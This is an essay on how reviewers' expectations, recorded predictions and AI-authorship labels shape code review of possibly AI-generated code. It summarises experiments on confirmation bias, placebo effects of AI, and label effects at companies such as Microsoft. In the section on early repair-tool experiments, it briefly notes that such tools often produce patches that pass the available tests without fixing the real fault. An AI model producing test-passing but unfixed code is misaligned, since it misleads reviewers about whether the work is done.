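Reviewers of a three-line function will probably all read every line, but they may ask different questions about what they read. The fault is in the last line, which returns the element at position `len(s) // 2`. The trusting reviewer asks whether that position is the middle of the list. She pictures a list of three elements, gets position 1, and moves on.

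Suppose the distrustful reviewer expects an off-by-one error, a common mistake in which a program counts one too many or one too few. He studies the line more carefully than she does, but he asks only whether the position should be one lower or one higher. He finds that position 1 is right for three elements and position 2 is right for five. This rules out the error he expected, and he may feel that he has checked the line, but he hasn't asked whether a single position is always enough.

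Reviewers cannot give every line of a larger change the same attention, and their expectations affect which lines they skip. Eye-tracking can record this directly, including for code labeled as AI-generated. Reviewers also sometimes explain their omissions this way. Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked developers why they had missed a fault caused by an absent value. Some said they had concentrated on the logic and neglected unusual cases. Others said they generally don't check for such faults because they assume a function will receive valid input.

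An expectation can also determine how a reviewer interprets an ambiguous line. A reviewer who trusts the model sees dropping the remainder with `//` as a deliberate and familiar way to find a middle position, while one who doesn't sees it as carelessness about lists that don't divide evenly. Neither can tell from the line alone what the model was supposed to do with an even-length list.

Even a reviewer who runs such a list may misunderstand what went wrong. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* reports that confirmation bias sometimes leads programmers to misidentify the cause of a failure while debugging. If a reviewer who expects an off-by-one error runs [1, 2, 3, 4] and gets 3, the result seems to confirm that the function has gone one place too far. He changes the position to `(len(s) - 1) // 2`. The function now returns 2, which is as far from the required 2.5 as before. The change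 doesn't affect odd-length lists, so they all still pass.

Some of Wason's students also held on to their guesses. After he told them that a rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted that rule in just over half of the cases. Three students later announced the same rule in different words. They did this even though Wason's answers were always clear and correct. A reviewer who runs code sees only what it returns and must decide whether that is right, which leaves more room for an expectation to influence that decision.

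### When does the reviewer stop?

A reviewer who expects correct code can reasonably stop sooner. With the invented figures used earlier for a quick read, each independent check that goes well multiplies the odds that the code is correct by 2.25. To become 95% sure, a reviewer who starts out 90% sure needs one good check, while a reviewer who starts out 40% sure needs five.

This holds only if each check could have given different results for correct and faulty code. The trusting reviewer's second odd-length list added almost no evidence to her first, so if she gives it full weight, she will stop testing with far more confidence than her tests support.

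Wason's students showed the same problem. Students whose first answer was wrong had tried an average of 3.7 sets, and at least one had tried only a single set, while those whose first answer was right had tried an average of eight. But the successful students also tried more varied sets, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the extra tests helped by themselves. Someone who guessed "increasing by two" would not have found the mistake by trying more sets that increased by two.

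A distrustful reviewer risks stopping at the first objection. He may send the median function back because it has no comment, without checking how it handles an even-length list. If the author adds a comment and the reviewer then approves the code, the suspicion has taken up time without removing the fault.

Deadlines also make reviewers stop early, whatever they expect. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, describes an experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen in which people who tested software by hand under time pressure achieved less in total but more per hour. This would happen if testers found the easy faults in their first few checks and the rest more slowly. Klayman and Ha note that people test more widely when they have enough opportunities and no pressure to decide quickly.

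Time pressure may do less harm if people have to explain their choices. The same review describes an experiment by Fehrenbacher and Smith on choosing software to buy. Under time pressure, people concentrated more on broad topics and less on details. They searched for information best when they were short of time and had to write down the reasons for their choice. This result is only suggestive for code review, because buying software is a different task, and writing down reasons for a choice is different from committing to a prediction before seeing the code.

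### Does expecting one fault hide the others?

A general expectation, such as "this model writes bad code", gives a reviewer no particular input to try. A specific one, such as "this model mishandles even-length lists", would lead the reviewer straight to the fault in the median function. But a reviewer looking for one kind of fault may overlook others.

Spadini and colleagues tested this with 85 developers, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each developer reviewed one of two Java changes, and each change contained three faults, two of one type and one of another. A randomly chosen half saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the two matching faults, while the others saw no comments. The researchers asked everyone to find as many faults as possible in as little time as possible, and to ignore style and design.

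In one change, the paired faults were missing checks for null, which marks an absent value in Java. A program that uses null like an ordinary value may crash. The researchers chose this fault because reviewers rarely check for null when a value comes from outside the function. The third fault made the function return a wrong value. The table shows how many of the 38 developers who reviewed this change found each fault that the comment did not point out.

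| Fault | Saw the comment (21 people) | Saw no comment (17 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The other missing null check | 13 (62%) | 2 (12%) |
| Wrong return value | 14 (67%) | 14 (82%) |

The odds of finding the other missing null check were about 12 times as high for reviewers who saw the comment, although with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 68. Everyone who found it after seeing the comment said the comment had influenced them at least somewhat.

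The other 47 developers reviewed a change whose paired faults were of a type reviewers normally look for. Here the comment made no detectable difference to either type of fault. A warning seems to help most when it names something the reviewer would not otherwise have checked.

The researchers also tested the developers for availability bias, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind. They flashed words containing the letter T on a screen, then asked whether more English words contain T or another letter. About 70% of the developers showed the bias by overestimating how many words contain T. Yet a comment about an ordinary fault did not noticeably distract them from other faults, so a bias found in a psychological test does not necessarily affect code review.

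Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments are helpful reminders and do not make reviewers less likely to find other faults. The evidence strongly supports the first conclusion but only weakly supports the second. Developers who saw the comment about null were about 16 percentage points less likely to find the wrong return value. The difference was not statistically significant, but a rough calculation from the counts gives a plausible range from a 43-point decrease to an 11-point increase. An experiment would need nearly 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 16 points.

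Even if the drawback is real, the comment was probably worth having. Of the two faults in the table, developers who saw the comment found an average of 1.3, compared with 0.9 for the others. These averages weight the faults equally, so a team that cares much more about wrong results than about crashes might not consider the comment worthwhile.

In an earlier experiment that Spadini and colleagues describe, reviewers who read the tests for a change before the code found more faults in the tests and as many faults in the code, but noticed fewer problems that would make the code harder to maintain. The researchers changed the reading order rather than the reviewers' expectations, but the result shows that attention to one thing can reduce attention to another.

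An author who forgot one null check may well have forgotten another, so the comment is evidence about the rest of the change. A reviewer who looks harder for missing null checks after reading it is therefore not necessarily biased. The reviewer would be biased if they then thought checks were missing where none were needed. The experiment measured only how many of the planted faults people found, so it cannot show whether the comment also led them to reject correct code.

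## What changes when the expectation is stated in advance?

Before opening the file with the median function, the distrustful reviewer might tell a colleague "this will be wrong", or he might think it and say nothing. His expectation is the same in both cases, so any difference in his verdict would have to come from stating it.

A literature search found no experiment in which people recorded a prediction about AI-generated code and then judged whether the code was correct. The evidence below is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from tasks such as comparing lines and solving word puzzles. A direct test would ask some reviewers to write down a prediction about each piece of AI-generated code, ask others only to think of one, and compare both groups' verdicts with an answer key.

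A few studies of programmers come close to testing this. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) compared what developers expected from an AI agent, recorded in a questionnaire before they used it, with their later experience. The questions covered things like ease of use, not whether particular code was right. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), programmers wrote their own solution before seeing an AI-generated one, because many people in pilot tests had copied the AI's code without fully understanding the problem. This committed the programmers to a solution, but not to a prediction about the AI's code.

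Khojah and colleagues found that 12 of their 32 participants changed what they looked for when code had an AI label. Those who trusted AI more looked for poor quality, and those who trusted it less looked for faulty logic. An expectation can evidently affect a review even when the reviewer makes no formal prediction.

### Writing a judgement down

The closest comparison between stating a judgement and merely having one is an experiment on social pressure, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955). The researchers asked 101 students which of three lines matched another in length. The answer was easy to see. In one version, the students sat behind partitions and watched lights that supposedly showed other participants' answers. The researchers controlled the lights, and on 24 of the 36 judgements the lights showed the others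 agreeing on a wrong answer.

Some students wrote down their own answer before seeing the others'. The table shows how often students in each group then gave the same wrong answer as the lights.

| What the student did first | Students | Average errors out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 13 | 5.92 |
| Wrote on a pad and erased it after each judgement | 11 | 3.90 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet and later threw it away | 11 | 1.37 |
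| Wrote on a signed sheet and handed it in | 13 | 1.38 |

Writing an answer on an erasable pad that nobody else would see cut the errors by about a third. Writing it on a signed sheet cut them by about three quarters, and an unsigned sheet worked just as well. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students treated the unsigned sheet as public because somebody could have read it. They thought the erasable pad helped partly by stopping students from misremembering their first answer after seeing other students' answers.

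Committing to their answers made these students more accurate because their first answers were nearly always right. They had also looked at the lines before writing anything. A reviewer who announces "this will be wrong" has not yet looked at the code, so if he defends that prediction as firmly as the students defended their answers, he will be defending a guess. The experiment instead supports having reviewers write down a verdict after reading the code but before reading colleagues' comments.

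The students were also resisting other people's opinions. People might change their minds more easily when the evidence comes from the code itself, as when a reviewer runs the function and gets an unexpected result.

### How a choice affects later evidence

Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018), in *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, studied how people use evidence that arrives after they have made a choice. Ten participants watched a cloud of moving dots for three quarters of a second, then said whether its direction was clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. They watched a second cloud, which could agree or disagree with that choice, and estimated the average direction of the two. The researchers modelled each estimate as a weighted sum:

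estimate = w₁ × first direction + w₂ × second direction + noise

w₂ was larger when the second cloud agreed with the participant's choice and smaller when it disagreed. If the choice had no effect, w₂ would have been the same in both cases. About a fifth of the choices were wrong, and the difference in w₂ followed what participants had chosen more closely than what the first cloud had shown. The researchers found the same pattern in data from 21 people who judged whether a series of numbers averaged above or below 50, saw more numbers, and then estimated the overall average.

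The final answers were estimates on a continuous scale, so the experiments didn't measure how often people reach wrong verdicts. An invented example shows how such weighting could affect a code review. With the figures used earlier, each good check multiplies the odds that the code is correct by 2.25, and a reviewer who starts out 40% sure needs five good checks to become 95% sure. Suppose he has committed to "wrong" and gives good results half the weight they deserve, so that each multiplies the odds by only 1.5 (the square root of 2.25). He then needs nine good checks. He still reaches 95%, unlike the reviewer in Rabin and Schrag's model who mistakes some good results for bad ones.

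Both experiments also included trials in which participants pressed a neutral button halfway through instead of reporting a choice. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of trial. After reporting a choice, participants gave later evidence less weight and earlier evidence more. Their overall estimates were about as accurate either way, because the two changes roughly cancelled out. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of stating a judgement, because participants did not know whether they would have to report one until they had seen the first set of evidence. But they may not have reached a judgement on the neutral trials, so the effect could come from deciding rather than from reporting.

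Confidence seems to make the bias worse. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* (2020) found in brain recordings that people who were highly confident in a decision processed confirming evidence more strongly and contrary evidence hardly at all. A reviewer's confidence may have little to do with how carefully they check. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a survey of about 460 researchers, confidence in evaluating AI-generated code was almost unrelated to the number of checking methods people reported (a correlation of 0.05) and more closely related to their confidence in the tool (0.33). The survey cannot show which kind of confidence came first.

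People also look for evidence that supports a choice they have already made. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports that participants gathered more information about the option they had already chosen, especially when they were confident, and so tended to keep their choice even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenter decided what they saw. A reviewer who has already committed to a judgment therefore has a reason to let somebody else pick the test inputs, or to use a test suite written beforehand.

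### Developers who recorded their forecasts

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial that compares programmers' recorded forecasts about AI with a measured result, but the forecasts were about time, not correctness. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each task.

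The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Instead, AI increased their time by 19%, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. After the trial, they still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, these figures correspond to a forecast of 76 minutes with AI, an actual time of 119 minutes, and a later estimate of 80 minutes.

The developers were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times on tasks where they could use AI, and 0.59 on the others. They were wrong about how AI affected their speed, and they had little chance to find out. Each developer did a task only once, either with AI or without it, so no single result could show that their forecast of AI's effect was wrong. They did see that much of the AI's output was unsuitable, since they accepted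 fewer than 44% of its suggestions, but they did not conclude that it was slowing them down.

Every developer recorded forecasts, so the trial cannot show whether recording them made the belief harder to give up. Its results also don't show how accurate verdicts on code are, because a developer can misjudge how many hours the work takes and still be right about every function. The trial does show that writing down a forecast isn't enough to correct a belief if the person never sees a result to compare it with.

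The slowdown may be out of date. METR (2026), whose researchers ran the trial, started a second one in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part before (range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (range 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial missed many of the tasks that would have best tested their high expectations.

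Learning about an earlier mistake may make people more cautious. In a survey about the effects of AI tools on people's work (METR, 2026), METR's own staff reported a smaller increase in the value of their work than any other group. METR suspects that its staff had the earlier gap between perceived and actual productivity in mind.

### Help from an AI that did not exist

People can also hold an expectation about AI when no AI is involved. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave three groups the same 20 word puzzles. They told one group that an AI system would adjust the difficulty using webcam readings of heart rate and facial expression, and another that a system would adjust it according to their mistakes. The third group expected no adjustment. No system adjusted the difficulty for any group.

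Among the 255 people in the analysis, those who believed the system was responding to their mistakes expected to do better than the group with no system, though the effect was small (r = 0.24). They also rated themselves higher afterwards, with a smaller effect (r = 0.17). The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. In a second experiment, 100 people worked both with and without the supposed webcam system, and this time they rated their performance higher with it. The number of errors did not differ significantly in either experiment.

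Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to lower people's expectations. Participants had to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Some read that an AI system had worsened earlier users' performance, and others read that the system had improved it. Again, there was no AI. Averaged over estimates made before and after the task, the 64 participants put their score at about 142 out of 200 with the system supposedly on and 130 with it off (dz = 0.53, a medium effect). The description they had read made no detectable difference.

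Participants' actual performance barely changed. They got 90.1% of the letters right with the supposed AI on and 89.4% with it off, and responded in 604 milliseconds with it on and 611 with it off. They believed the AI gave them nearly 13 extra correct answers out of 200, but the actual difference was between one and two.

In a follow-up, 90 people read only the negative description. Those who had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster and to do better overall. If reviewers are similar, a manager who says "this model is unreliable" may not change what they expect, especially if they aren't paying close attention.

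Code reviewers may well differ from the people in these experiments. The participants in the letter experiment had no background in computer science, and only 27 of the 64 fully believed that the AI was real. They were also judging their own performance, whereas a reviewer judges an AI's output. The experiments are still a reason not to measure review quality by asking reviewers how well they did.

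### Predictions that can turn out to be false

Suppose the distrustful reviewer says "AI can't code" before opening the median function. He can keep that view whatever the result, because he can treat a failure as confirmation and dismiss a success by saying that the task was easy or that the real fault is somewhere he hasn't looked.

He could instead write "it will fail on lists of even length, 70%", and add that [1, 2, 3, 4] should return 2.5. He has then chosen the test and the required result before seeing how the function behaves. When it returns 3, nobody can accuse him of inventing the objection afterwards. If it had returned 2.5, he would have to admit that his prediction was wrong.

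The precise prediction also makes one test much more informative. Suppose he thinks that a function that handles even-length lists properly has an 80% chance of being otherwise correct. Before the test, he should give the function a 24% chance of being correct (0.3 × 0.8). If it returns 2.5 and he takes that as proof that it handles even-length lists properly, the chance rises to 80%. If it returns 3, the chance falls to zero.

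Scientists use preregistration for a similar purpose. They publish their hypotheses and analysis methods before collecting data, so that they cannot decide afterwards what counts as success. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which people predicted the choices an AI model would make. The researchers registered in advance which model they would use, how many people they would recruit and how they would measure the predictions' accuracy.

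A single 70% prediction can fail without being unreasonable, since the reviewer allowed a 30% chance of that. A series of them is harder to excuse. If he makes twenty such predictions about unrelated functions, about 14 should come true. If only seven do, he was almost certainly too pessimistic, because accurate 70% predictions would do that badly only about once in 800 such series. He can also give each prediction a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error:

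score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the predicted failure happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best average in the long run by stating the probability he believes. A 70% prediction scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it does not. If he makes twenty predictions at 70% and seven come true, his average is 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 he would get by saying 50% every time.

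A reviewer may want an exact prediction to come true as much as a vague one, because he has committed himself to it either way. Deutsch and Gerard's results suggest keeping the prediction in a private note, which would prevent him from misremembering it without giving him an audience to impress. He should also remember that checking the prediction tests for only one fault.

### Considering the opposite

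Another possible remedy is to ask people to imagine that they are wrong. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argue that several biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In two experiments with 150 people in all, they prompted participants to consider the opposite, in one while assessing new evidence on social issues and in the other while testing an impression of somebody's personality. They present the technique as a corrective for both kinds of judgement.

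Later research tested the idea on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they saw first. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, asked experts in a real-world setting to list arguments against the number they had been given, which reduced its influence. In a second study, the number and considering the opposite had additive effects, which suggests that the counterarguments offset the number's effect without removing it.

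Such a prompt might work even after a reviewer has read the code. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* reports that people's brains still registered evidence against an earlier choice, but used it less in later decisions. If something similar happens in code review, a reviewer may have noticed the relevant detail but given it too little weight.

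The reviewer who trusts the median function could ask which list would make it fail if it were wrong. That should lead her to vary the lists she tests, much as the DAX and MED labels led people to vary their numbers. The reviewer who distrusts the function could ask what he would expect to see if it were correct, and might then realise that his first objections would apply to correct code too.

None of these experiments involved code, and the technique could do harm if every reviewer were asked the same question. Asking only "how might this be wrong?" prompts reviewers who trust the model to consider the opposite of what they expect. Reviewers who already distrust it would be prompted to find more reasons for their doubts, and may reject more correct code.

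## Does an AI label change how identical code is read and judged?

A label, such as a line in the pull request saying that the author used an AI assistant, can create an expectation in the reviewer. To isolate the label's effect, researchers show people identical code and change only what they say about its author. If the reviews then differ consistently, the label caused the difference.

In experiments on identical code, an AI label sometimes changed how long reviewers looked at the code, where they looked and, in some groups, what they thought of the author. It had much less effect on their judgements of the code itself. Only one study compared reviewers' verdicts with known answers, and it had ten participants.

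### Early experiments with repair tools

The first of these experiments came before ChatGPT, when a "machine" author usually meant an automated program repair tool, which produces a small change, or patch, to fix a known fault in a program.

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, asked 37 computer science students to judge 60 pull requests while in a brain scanner. People had written all of the pull requests, which came from open-source C and C++ projects. Before each one, the students saw a picture of a man, a woman or a computer as its supposed author for five seconds. They then had 25 seconds to read the change, which usually affected two or three lines, and accept or reject it. The researchers prepared two versions of the set and gave every pull request a different label in each.

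| Supposed author | Share accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 78.0% | 21.7 seconds |
| Man | 79.7% | 21.7 seconds |
| Woman | 84.4% | 20.8 seconds |

Acceptance rates differed significantly across the three labels, and Huang and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to accept a machine's code. They put the gap at 4 percentage points, which matches the difference between the computer label and the average of the two human labels. The gap between the computer label and the man's label alone is less than 2 points. With about 570 verdicts per label, I roughly calculate that acceptance under the computer label could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points lower to 3 points higher than under the man's. Most of the significant result comes from the high acceptance of code with a woman's picture, so the experiment is weak evidence that reviewers reject code because a machine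 wrote it.

The students' opinions were more one-sided than their verdicts. When the researchers later asked them to compare the machine's changes with the human ones, they made 23 remarks that the machine's were worse and 8 that they were better. One student found the machine's code "more confusing and harder to read". The question asked for a comparison, which may have encouraged them to name a difference. The researchers used the brain scans to study how men and women responded to code by men and women, so the scans can't resolve this.

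A 25-second limit also leaves time for little more than a first impression. Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, gave reviewers up to ten minutes per patch and let them browse the whole code base. Their ten students judged six patches to JFreeChart, a Java library for drawing charts. A repair tool had produced two, and people had written the other four. For each student, the researchers randomly attributed three patches to a repair tool called jGenProg and three to a programmer named David Gilbert.

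The students accepted 60% of the patches with the machine label and 52% of those with the human label. They spent just under six minutes on each patch under either label. Neither difference was statistically significant, but there were at most 30 verdicts per label. By a rough calculation, the true difference in acceptance could be anywhere from 17 points against the machine label to 33 points in its favour, so the experiment could easily have missed a strong bias in either direction.

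Eye tracking showed that the students spent more of their time on the changed code and its surroundings when the patch had a human label, and more on the tests when it had a machine label. Bertram and colleagues suggest two reasons. Repair tools often produce patches that pass the available tests without fixing the underlying problem, so the students may have wanted to check for that. Or they may have found the machine-labelled code less readable and turned to the tests instead. Reading the tests would help with the first concern only if the students also noticed which cases the tests left out.

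Afterwards, the students rated the human-labelled patches higher for readability and style, but the machine-labelled patches higher for overall quality. They also said they would be more comfortable giving a critical task to the machine. The apparent direction of the bias therefore depended on what the students were asked.

### When an engineer has used AI

Many AI labels now mean that a person had help from an AI system. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research*, showed 1,026 engineers the same Python code. They told some that another engineer had written it with AI assistance, and others that the engineer had written it without AI. On average, reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower when they believed the engineer had used AI.

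According to *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025), a news report on the research, the average rating of the engineer's competence fell 9%, from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale. The average ratings of the work's quality, 7.02 and 6.90 in the two groups, did not differ significantly (p = 0.265). From these figures, the true difference in quality ratings could still plausibly be as large as a third of a point, about half of the fall in competence.

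Reviewers could be reasoning soundly when they think less of an author who used AI. A good function is weaker evidence of a colleague's skill if an AI system wrote most of it than if the colleague wrote it alone, so a reviewer can reasonably give the colleague less credit without thinking any less of the code.

This reasoning does not explain why only some reviewers lowered their ratings. The experiment took place at a large Chinese technology company that had given all its engineers an AI coding assistant. Reviewers who had not adopted the assistant lowered their ratings by 0.90 points when the author had used AI, while the ratings from reviewers who had adopted it did not change significantly. If the reviewers were only discounting the AI's share of the work, both groups should have done so, unless they disagreed about how large that share was.

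The engineers chose for themselves whether to use the assistant, and those who already respected AI-assisted work may have been more likely to try it. If so, using it did not change their opinion, and the penalty may not disappear once everyone uses AI. A company could test whether using the assistant changes engineers' opinions by giving it to a random half of them first and comparing how the two halves rate the same code.

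The results also differed by the supposed author's gender. Using AI lowered the competence rating by 0.83 points for women and 0.41 for men. This difference is uncertain, since a rough calculation gives it a plausible range from slightly below zero to 0.90. Reviewers credited women with 35% of the AI-assisted work and men with 40%, but the gap in competence ratings remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in credit.

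Engineers seem to expect some penalty of this kind. Çıtak reports a survey of 919 engineers about whether their manager would think less of their coding ability after learning that they used AI. Among those who expected a minimal penalty, 61% had adopted the AI assistant, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. Where disclosure is voluntary, this worry could also lead people to use AI without saying so, and the absence of an AI label would then be weak evidence that a person wrote the code.

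### Job titles mattered at Microsoft, but the AI label did not

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind by number of reviews. In October and November 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. They read in the description that the author either had or had not used AI to help generate the code. They also saw the author's job title, either Level 1 (the most junior) or Principal (several grades higher). The researchers assigned both labels at random.

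After each review, the engineers rated the code's quality, readability and security, and then the author's competence. Butler and colleagues report that competence ratings were 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary) lower with the AI label, with a plausible range from 0.13 lower to 0.06 higher. The penalty that Acar and colleagues found would be about 0.28 standard deviations, well outside that range. The label did not detectably change ratings of the code either.

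The author's job title did make a difference. The same code scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher when it was attributed to a Principal engineer, and the author's competence was rated about 0.18 higher. A rise of 0.15 would move a piece of code from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. This shift is small, but it appeared in ratings of quality, readability and security, and it was about the same for junior and senior reviewers.

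Whether this is a bias depends on what the engineers were judging. Senior engineers may well write better code on average, so a reviewer who can't see every fault could reasonably use the author's job title as evidence of quality. Using the title to judge readability is harder to defend, because anyone who has just read the code knows how easy it was to read. The engineers didn't leave noticeably more comments on the junior authors' code, so it isn't clear that the title would have changed the outcome of a real pull request.

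Butler and colleagues estimate how much this might matter outside an experiment. An earlier analysis of more than two million code reviews at Google found that senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of meeting strong resistance from reviewers than junior engineers. Their code may have been better, or reviewers may have treated equally good code differently. In standard deviations, the difference at Google is 0.53, and the effect of job title on competence ratings in the Microsoft experiment is 0.18. Reviewer bias could therefore explain about a third of the difference at Google (0.18 ÷ 0.53). Resistance to a pull request is not the same as a rating of someone's competence, and Butler and colleagues treat the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

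The effect of a code author's seniority may depend on the reviewers. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Yabesi and others in which the author's seniority changed how long university students spent on a pull request but not how they rated its quality. Butler and colleagues suggest that people who work in a hierarchy every day are more likely to treat a job title as a sign of skill.

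### Did the reviewers notice the AI label?

Some participants in Butler and colleagues' study may have missed the AI label, which was one sentence in the description, with no highlighting or icon. The researchers did not ask each participant whether the code's author had used AI. The job title was more prominent because participants saw it before each review and it stayed at the top of the page beside the author's name and picture.

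If only some reviewers noticed the sentence, the average result understates its effect on them:

measured effect = share of reviewers who noticed × effect on those who noticed

The data are consistent with an average fall in rated competence of up to 0.13 standard deviations. If the label had the full effect found by Acar and colleagues, 0.28, but only on reviewers who noticed it, the average fall would stay within that range as long as fewer than about 46% noticed (0.13 ÷ 0.28). The data therefore rule out a penalty of that size among those who noticed the label only if about half or more of all reviewers noticed it.

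Participants could write further remarks after each review, and 28 of the 238 remarks on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of the 236 on the other code. This is evidence that some participants had read the AI label, but it doesn't show how many, because others may have noticed it and seen no reason to mention it.

Participants had to answer a question about the author's job level, and only 48% of the answers matched the title on the page. The answers had a correlation of 0.41 with participants' ratings of the code's quality, compared with only 0.09 for the title on the page. Butler and colleagues think many participants misunderstood the question and gave the level they believed the code deserved. One person in a pilot test had done this because the question seemed too easy. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the answers, and inattention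 could explain part of the mismatch.

Each engineer also saw both versions of the AI sentence, so an attentive participant could have guessed what the researchers were studying and avoided showing any prejudice against AI. But the engineers saw both job titles too, and still favoured senior authors.

### More time, but the same scanning

Khojah and colleagues made their AI label hard to miss by highlighting selected parts of four Python files, averaging 77 lines each, and adding a header attributing the code to an AI tool. The tool, CodeForgeAI, was fictional, so that participants' experience with real products would not affect the results. The 32 practitioners came from 20 organisations and had worked in software for seven years on average. Other participants saw each labelled part without the label.

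An eye tracker recorded how long participants looked at each part of the code. The label made little difference for very short or simple code, but the extra time grew with complexity. On a six-line part with nested conditions, participants spent about 5 seconds more than the average of 15. On a 25-line part, they spent about 15 seconds more, an increase of 60%.

Many participants said they read labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues measured thoroughness by how far the eyes jump from one point to the next, assuming that careful, line-by-line reading produces shorter jumps. The label did not change this distance, so they conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly.

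That conclusion depends on what eye movements mean, and researchers disagree about this. Bertram and colleagues expected reviewers with less trust to make shorter jumps, as a sign of disorganised searching. Huang and colleagues treat longer jumps as a sign that something meaningful has drawn the eye from a distance. Thinking hard while staring at one difficult line can also add time without changing the jumps. Khojah and colleagues themselves cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of its faults, so the extra time may not have been wasted.

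The header also contained a prompt, supposedly the request someone had typed to the AI tool. Fourteen participants said they used it in their review. Some treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. Others read it first to learn what the code was for. Participants who saw the same code without a label had no prompt to read, so some of the extra time may have come from reading the prompt rather than from beliefs about AI. For the median function, a reviewer who saw the prompt "the usual median, averaging the two middle values" would know exactly what to check.

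Participants' beliefs about AI affected how some of them read the labelled code. One game developer said that if a person had written strangely complex code, "there's probably a reason behind it", but the same complexity in an AI system's function would just look strange. An unusual line can thus count in favour of a human author and against an AI system, so doubt about the author can affect a judgement both directly and through how the reviewer reads the code.

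The label also changed what some participants looked for. A test manager expected more logical errors from people and more quality problems from AI, and so paid less attention to the logic of code labelled as AI-generated. A software developer believed that AI-generated code can pass its tests and still be logically wrong, and spent about two minutes on a single labelled part. The developer would probably have been more likely than the test manager to find the fault in the median function if it had carried an AI label, because that code is tidy but its logic is wrong. The test manager's approach would have been more useful on correct but badly organised code.

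These participants saw a false label, but Tang and colleagues (2024), whose study Khojah and colleagues describe, used code that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had generated. Developers who knew where the code came from searched more and looked back and forth more often between the code and its comments. Together with Bertram's result on tests, this suggests that reviewers who think a machine wrote something often look for a second source to compare it with, such as a test, a comment or a prompt.

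### Why do the results differ?

Butler and colleagues found no AI penalty, whereas earlier researchers had found one. They argue that the penalty depends on the setting, and do not dispute the earlier results. The results also differ less for judgements of the code alone.

| Study | Reviewers | What the label told them | Judgement of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 37 students | A computer wrote it | Accepted slightly less often than a man's code |
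| Bertram and colleagues | 10 students | A repair tool wrote it | No detectable difference in acceptance; mixed ratings |
| Acar and colleagues | 1,026 engineers | An engineer used AI | No significant difference in rated quality |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers | An engineer used AI | No detectable difference in ratings |
| Khojah and colleagues | 32 practitioners | An AI tool wrote parts of it | Studied reading, not verdicts |

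The clearest AI penalty in these experiments was that people who had used AI were judged less competent. Acar and colleagues found this penalty and Butler and colleagues did not, so their disagreement most needs explaining.

Butler and colleagues favour an explanation based on the reviewers' own use of AI. Of their participants, 98% used AI to generate code at least occasionally, and 81% used it in code reviews. In the Chinese company, only 41% of engineers had tried the assistant after a year, and those who had adopted it imposed no penalty either. Reviewers' AI use fits both sets of results better than any other single explanation. But the experiments also differed in country, company, code and wording, and perhaps in how many people noticed the label. Separating these causes would require running the same experiment in both kinds of company.

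Familiarity explains the students' judgements less well. Bertram and colleagues cite earlier research in which inexperienced programmers trusted a repair tool's patches more than human ones, and the students in their own study rated the machine-labelled patches higher overall. Huang and colleagues also tested University of Michigan students in the same period, but those students mostly criticised the machine's code. The contrast may be partly chance, because the two groups saw different code, had very different amounts of time, and one had only ten members.

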